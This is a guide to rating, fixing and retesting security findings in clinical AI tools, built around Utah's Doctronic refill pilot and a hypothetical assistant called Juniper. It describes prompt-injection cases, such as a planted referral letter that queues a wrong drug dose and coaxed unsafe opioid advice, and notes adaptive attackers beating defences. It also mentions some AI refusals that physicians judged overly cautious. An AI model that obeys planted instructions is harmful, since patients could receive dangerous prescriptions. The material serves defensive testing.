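Doctronic's best answer is that the pilot has controls outside the model. Its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News for *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the pilot can only renew existing prescriptions, checks doses against outside clinical databases and passes anomalies to a physician. The pilot excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Mindgard's attack also affected only its own session. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews any prescription made through the company's national service.

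Neither side established what would happen if someone attacked the pilot. Mindgard tested a different system, and its founder accepted that the firm couldn't prove or disprove that another version existed. Mindgard's list of findings includes the note but not a doctor acting on it. Pavelle said the pilot would reject the same prompts, but he supported this by describing the design, not with test results.

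The OxyContin example was also easy for Doctronic to answer, because a simple rule excludes the drug. A harder test would try to make the pilot renew a permitted drug that the patient should have stopped taking. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software checks the drug and dose against a photo of the label and against dispensing records from Surescripts, a US network. But it asks the patient about side effects, allergies and new illnesses, and dispensing records can't confirm most of those answers.

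Public descriptions of the checks don't fully agree either. Pavelle said the system pulls medications from the patient's medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, recommends encouraging access to a full health record but not requiring it. The difference matters because a dispensing record may still show a drug as active after a doctor has stopped it.

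The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and concludes that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". An attacker isn't a typical user, so this does little to address Mindgard's concern. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems right. The stakes have since grown, because three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, now have pilots (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

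Anyone rating a finding like Mindgard's should therefore ask whether the output had effects beyond the text, such as changing a record, queuing an order, reaching another person or sending data out. If the testers don't know, they should say so in the report, and the rater shouldn't assume that an untested control works.

### A way to rate findings

The clinic and the testers can rate each finding by asking five questions. They should agree on the steps before testing, because the size of each adjustment depends on judgement.

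| Question | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| How bad is the harm if the attack succeeds? | Sets the starting level: low for a nuisance, medium for temporary harm, high for serious injury or disclosure of one patient's record, critical for a likely death |
| How many people could it reach? | Up one level if the same fault exposes patients across the clinic |
| What access does the attacker need? | Down one level if only a few administrators have it |
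| How often does it work? | Down one level only if persistent, adaptive attackers almost never succeed |
| What stands between the output and the patient? | Down one level for a check that testers have tried and failed to get past |

A low success rate rarely justifies a lower rating, since an attacker can usually try again. A control should not lower the rating just because it appears in the vendor's diagram. When a control does lower the rating, the report should also give the rating the finding would have if the control failed, because a later software update may remove the control without anyone noticing that a serious finding's lower rating depended on it.

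### Three findings on Juniper

In the first finding, a nurse gets Juniper to recommend a dangerous opioid dose by typing a misleading request. The rating is low because only she sees the answer, and the test log shows no saved note, tool call or message. It would rise if Juniper saved the advice to a chart, as in Mindgard's test of the clinical note, or if the clinic gave patients the same chat screen. A patient in distress who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice may be both the attacker and the person harmed.

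In the next finding, a planted referral letter put a refill for amlodipine 20 mg in the queue in 18 of 60 runs before the vendor changed the tool. The patient's real dose is 5 mg, and the clinic's pharmacist judges that the error could cause serious injury. Anyone who can send the clinic a letter can try the attack. A clinician has to sign the refill before it reaches the patient, but nobody has measured how often clinicians catch the error, so the rating stays high.

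Finally, a doctor's account retrieved the notes of patient B, whom the doctor doesn't treat, in all ten attempts. The rating for this finding starts at high and rises to critical because the missing check exposes every patient in the clinic. The disclosure can't be undone once someone has read the record.

After the vendor makes the refill tool reject any dose that differs from the medication list, the rating for the wrong dose falls to medium for established patients. It stays high for new patients if the dose on the list was copied from the letter.

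### Where the standard score fits badly

Security teams usually rate faults with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the fault, how complex the attack is, what login it requires, whether it needs a user's help, and how much it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The table shows reasonable base scores for Juniper's three findings under version 3.1, which is still widely used.

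| Finding | CVSS base score | CVSS band | Rating by the five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice shown only to the attacker | 4.3 | Medium | Low |
| Wrong dose awaiting signature | 6.5 | Medium | High |
| Another patient's record disclosed | 6.5 | Medium | Critical |

A hospital that sets repair deadlines by CVSS band would give all three findings the same deadline. The base score has no field for injury to a patient, so a dangerous dose counts as a loss of integrity, like any other corrupted data. It also has no field for an attack's success rate. Attack complexity is rated only low or high, and neither rating describes an attack that works in 30% of runs.

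CVSS also has no natural category for a letter that arrives by post. The wrong-dose finding scores 6.5 if the scorer treats the letter as a network attack, but 5.5 if they treat it as a local file that a user has to open. Similar judgements may explain part of the gap between the two published scores for EchoLeak.

CVSS version 4.0 lets a hospital record a threat to human safety when it adjusts a score for its own setting, but the vendor's base score leaves out that threat. CVSS remains useful for ordinary faults, such as a session token that still works after logout, and many hospitals' tracking systems require it. The report can give both ratings and explain any large difference.

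### Whether clinician review is a safeguard

Having a clinician review AI drafts is sensible, but it isn't evidence that reviewers catch errors. Vendors often respond to a finding like the wrong dose by saying that a clinician reviews everything. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends that a clinician review and edit every draft before release.

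The most direct evidence is a 2025 simulation in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted portal messages, some containing serious mistakes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that most of the doctors missed significant errors. Doctors in a simulation may be less careful than in practice because no real patient is involved, or more careful because they know someone is watching. Still, the result is enough to reject the assumption that a doctor's signature makes a wrong draft safe.

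Studies of real use provide less direct evidence. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from audit logs that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them.

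These figures show that clinicians weren't approving every draft automatically. But a doctor may discard a draft because it is too long, or edit its tone and leave a wrong dose in place. The New York system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave clinicians more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on 146,000 portal conversations, warns that correcting mistakes can use up the time the drafts were meant to save. The extra work gives a busy clinic a reason to check drafts less carefully.

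In Doctronic's pilot, the AI recommended prescription renewal in 72% of cases over five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

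Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned about nine, and the second cleared about six of those. Doctors evidently differ on what needs checking. The second physician seems to have seen only the questioned cases, so an error the first physician missed would count as agreement with the recommendation. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although Utah has begun an independent review.

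The larger problem is that the agreement rate doesn't show how well reviewers catch the system's errors. A 91% rate could come from careful doctors checking a good system or from hurried doctors approving whatever it proposes. To tell these apart, someone has to plant known errors and see whether the doctors catch them.

Juniper's testers can do this in the test environment. Suppose ten clinicians each review 20 drafts, four of which contain an error that the pharmacist considers dangerous. They approve 22 of the 40 dangerous drafts, or 55%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 69%. The true interval is probably wider because some clinicians are more careful than others. If the planted letter puts a wrong dose in the queue 30% of the time, review would reduce the chance of a signed wrong dose to about 0.30 × 0.55, or 16.5%.

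Even that may be too optimistic, because the same letter can also alter the summary. In a better test, the clinician sees the altered summary and the wrong refill together. The vendor can then add the dose from the medication list or pharmacy record to the approval screen, and the testers can measure whether more clinicians notice the error.

Clinician review therefore counts as a safeguard to the extent that someone has measured it. For Juniper's refill, a 45% catch rate is valuable, but it wouldn't justify lowering the rating by a whole level.

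### Choosing a fix

Five kinds of fix are common, and each leaves something exposed.

| Fix | What it could do for Juniper | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The refill tool can write only to the open chart | A wrong dose in that chart |
| Fixed rules outside the model | The server rejects a dose that differs from a trusted record | An error in the record, or a misleading summary |
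| Separation of untrusted text | The model preparing the refill never reads the letter | A false dose that looks like ordinary data |
| Filters | Software removes text that looks like an attack | New wordings, and honest letters blocked by mistake |
| Model update | The new model follows fewer planted instructions | The remaining attacks, and new faults |

Narrower permissions are usually the best place to start, because they limit the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet. They are also the only real fix for the disclosure of B's notes. They cause some inconvenience, for instance to a doctor covering for a colleague, so the clinic needs a way to grant access in such cases and record it.

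Fixed rules suit decisions that software can check against a reliable source, and Doctronic's pilot relies heavily on them. The policy office's memorandum describes a formulary (a list of permitted drugs) with about 190 medicines. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Before launch, clinical experts recommended removing several others.

Yet the same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and states that the same reasoning applies to its whole class. It proposes that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone have recent blood tests on file and see a physician by day 90. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it proposes questions about bleeding before each refill and regular visits to a doctor. Software could have enforced the original list perfectly and still allowed renewals that the state now considers too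 risky. A pharmacist therefore has to judge whether the rules are right, in addition to a security tester confirming that the code follows them.

The software has to split the work to keep untrusted text away from the model that prepares the refill. One model reads the referral letter and fills in three fields: a drug from a fixed list, a dose as a number and a date. Ordinary code checks the fields and passes them to a second model, which prepares the refill without seeing the letter. A planted instruction can't fit in a number field, but the attacker can still make the first model enter 20 instead of 5, so the dose needs checking against another record. The method also works poorly for summaries, which may need the letter's full wording.

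Filters and model updates are useful mainly for tasks like these, where no fixed rule can determine whether an answer is right. Both can quickly reduce the number of successful attacks.

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such defences weaken considerably when attackers can see the answers and try again. Claude Opus 5 failed against an adaptive attacker in some coding scenarios, even with extra safeguards. Sakib and colleagues' defence for teams of medical agents let through far more attacks once the attacker could adapt.

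A permission check in code doesn't have this weakness, since rewording a letter won't change whose chart the server opens. An attacker would have to find a fault in the code or cause harm with an action it permits. The second happened with Kearns's redesigned report writer, where a list of permitted tools stopped every tool attack but false diagnoses still got through. For Juniper, the clinic should ask for permissions and dose rules first, then use the other fixes to protect summaries and draft replies.

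### Closing a finding

Axios' account of the Doctronic case also shows how a company can close a finding without fixing it. Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It replied on 27 January that the flaws still existed, and support closed the ticket again two days after that. Pavelle said the company welcomes responsible disclosure, so its support desk may not have known where to send a security report. Because Cobalt reported low repair rates for AI findings, it is worth checking at any vendor whether closed findings were actually fixed.

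The clinic should count a finding as closed only after someone other than the developer who fixed it has:

1. rerun the original attack on the version that clinicians will use
2. tried new wordings with the same goal, written by someone who hasn't seen the fix
3. tried the same goal through other routes, such as a portal message instead of a letter
4. confirmed that ordinary requests still work

The less often the attack worked before the fix, the more reruns the testers need.

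If the vendor can't fix a finding soon, the clinic can turn off the affected function. Juniper, for example, can still summarise charts while the refill tool is off. Accepting the risk should require a named clinical leader's signature, a reason and an expiry date, so that the finding is reviewed again.

### When to retest

A yearly test isn't enough for a product that may change every month. These events should trigger a retest, and its scope should depend on what changed.

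| Change | Minimum retest for Juniper |
|---|---|
| New model version | Full regression set, plus fresh attacks on the highest-rated routes |
| New system prompt or filter | Full regression set, including ordinary letters |
| New data source | Injection, false-data and access tests for that source |
| New or changed tool | Direct requests to the tool, then attempts to trigger it from untrusted text |
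| New login or permission settings | Access test with every role |
| Looser rules for escalation or approval | Attacks that the old rules stopped |
| Serious incident in a similar product | Tests of the same weakness |

Doctronic's plans include several of these changes. The AI didn't recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This could help patients waiting for medicine, but escalation is one of the controls Pavelle cited in answer to Mindgard. A tester would want to check that the new settings still stop suspicious requests. The company also hopes to add drugs to its formulary, which would call for a pharmacist's review as well as a security test.

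The policy office wants patients to be encouraged to share their full health records. This would make renewals clinically safer by giving the system allergies and recent laboratory results, but it would also bring in free text from other organisations. If the model reads that text directly, it creates a new way to plant instructions.

The regression set is the fixed collection of tests the clinic reruns after each change. Juniper's should contain every attack that has worked, a clean copy of each document, the access tests for all roles, and ordinary tasks the product must still do correctly. The testers should keep some attacks secret from the vendor so nobody can tune the product to pass them. They should also replace tests that every version passes, though a short test of an old, dangerous fault is worth keeping.

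Vendors sometimes change a model without notice. A small set of harmless tests run nightly on the test copy can reveal this if the copy uses the same model version as the live product. If the answers shift sharply, the clinic can compare version numbers and start the larger retest.

### A release rule with numbers

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticises a system in which companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate and study performance after deployment. A clinic can avoid a small version of the same problem by writing its release rule before it sees the results. For Juniper, the rule might require:

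- no unauthorised record in the retrieved text, in any access test
- no wrong dose in the queue in 300 attacked runs, spread over at least 60 different letters
- an increase in allergy omissions under attack whose 95% interval stays below five percentage points
- correct answers to at least 95% of ordinary requests, with refusals below 2%
- no open critical or high findings, and an owner and repair date for each medium one

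These thresholds are illustrative. The clinic's pharmacist might want a stricter limit on omissions, and a larger hospital could do more test runs. Even one record returned without authorisation should block release, because it reveals a fault in the permission check. Errors in summaries should be reported as a rate with a confidence interval.

Suppose Juniper's new version passes the access tests and puts no wrong doses in the queue for established patients. It omits the allergy in 9 of 300 attacked summaries and 6 of 300 clean ones. The increase is one percentage point, with a 95% interval that extends to about 3.5 points if the runs are independent, so the version passes this test too. But for a new patient, Juniper still takes the dose from the referral letter. The clinic can release the summaries for all patients and the refill tool for established patients, and keep the refill tool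 off for new patients until it has a second source for the dose.

The clinic can also release the product in stages. Doctronic's draft agreement called for a physician to review the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they went to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce later described a broader first phase in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), its reply to a medical licensing board that wanted the pilot suspended. Physicians review every renewal until the system has shown "consistent safety", then review renewals soon after they are issued, and finally check a random sample. The letter doesn't include an error rate that would count as safe, although the agreement refers to benchmarks for each phase.

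If all 250 early cases had been free of serious errors, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. A review of ordinary patients' cases also measures mistakes rather than resistance to attack, since few of them will be trying to deceive the system.

Random samples have a similar limit. According to The Next Web, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals in the final phase. At 10%, reviewers have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of 20 bad renewals, so they would probably notice a widespread fault. But if an attacker targets one patient, there is a 90% chance that nobody reviews that renewal. The fixed checks therefore have to work before the clinic or vendor reduces human review.

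### What the buyer's report should contain

A hospital buyer needs enough detail to tell whether the testers examined the product it will use. The Doctronic dispute centred on the lack of that information. The report should start with the product version, model version, settings, connected tools and test dates, and explain how the testers confirmed that they had reached the right system.

For each finding, it should give:

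- the attacker's access and route, with the harmful goal
- the number of attempts and successes, with an interval and the results of clean runs
- the furthest point the output reached, such as the screen, a saved note, the order queue or an outside server
- the controls the testers tried to get past, listed separately from those the vendor only described
- the rating by the five questions and the CVSS score, with reasons
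- the fix, the retest result and any remaining exposure

The buyer also needs to know what the testers left out and why, and who paid for the test. If the vendor relies on clinician review, the report should include how many planted errors the reviewers caught. Working attack text belongs in a restricted appendix, since another clinic may use the same product.

A one-page summary for clinicians can be more useful than the full findings. Juniper's might include instructions to check the allergy list whenever an AI-generated summary draws on an outside letter, and to enter refills for new patients by hand. The hospital should also receive the regression set, or a contractual right to have it run, so it can repeat the test when the vendor announces the next model.
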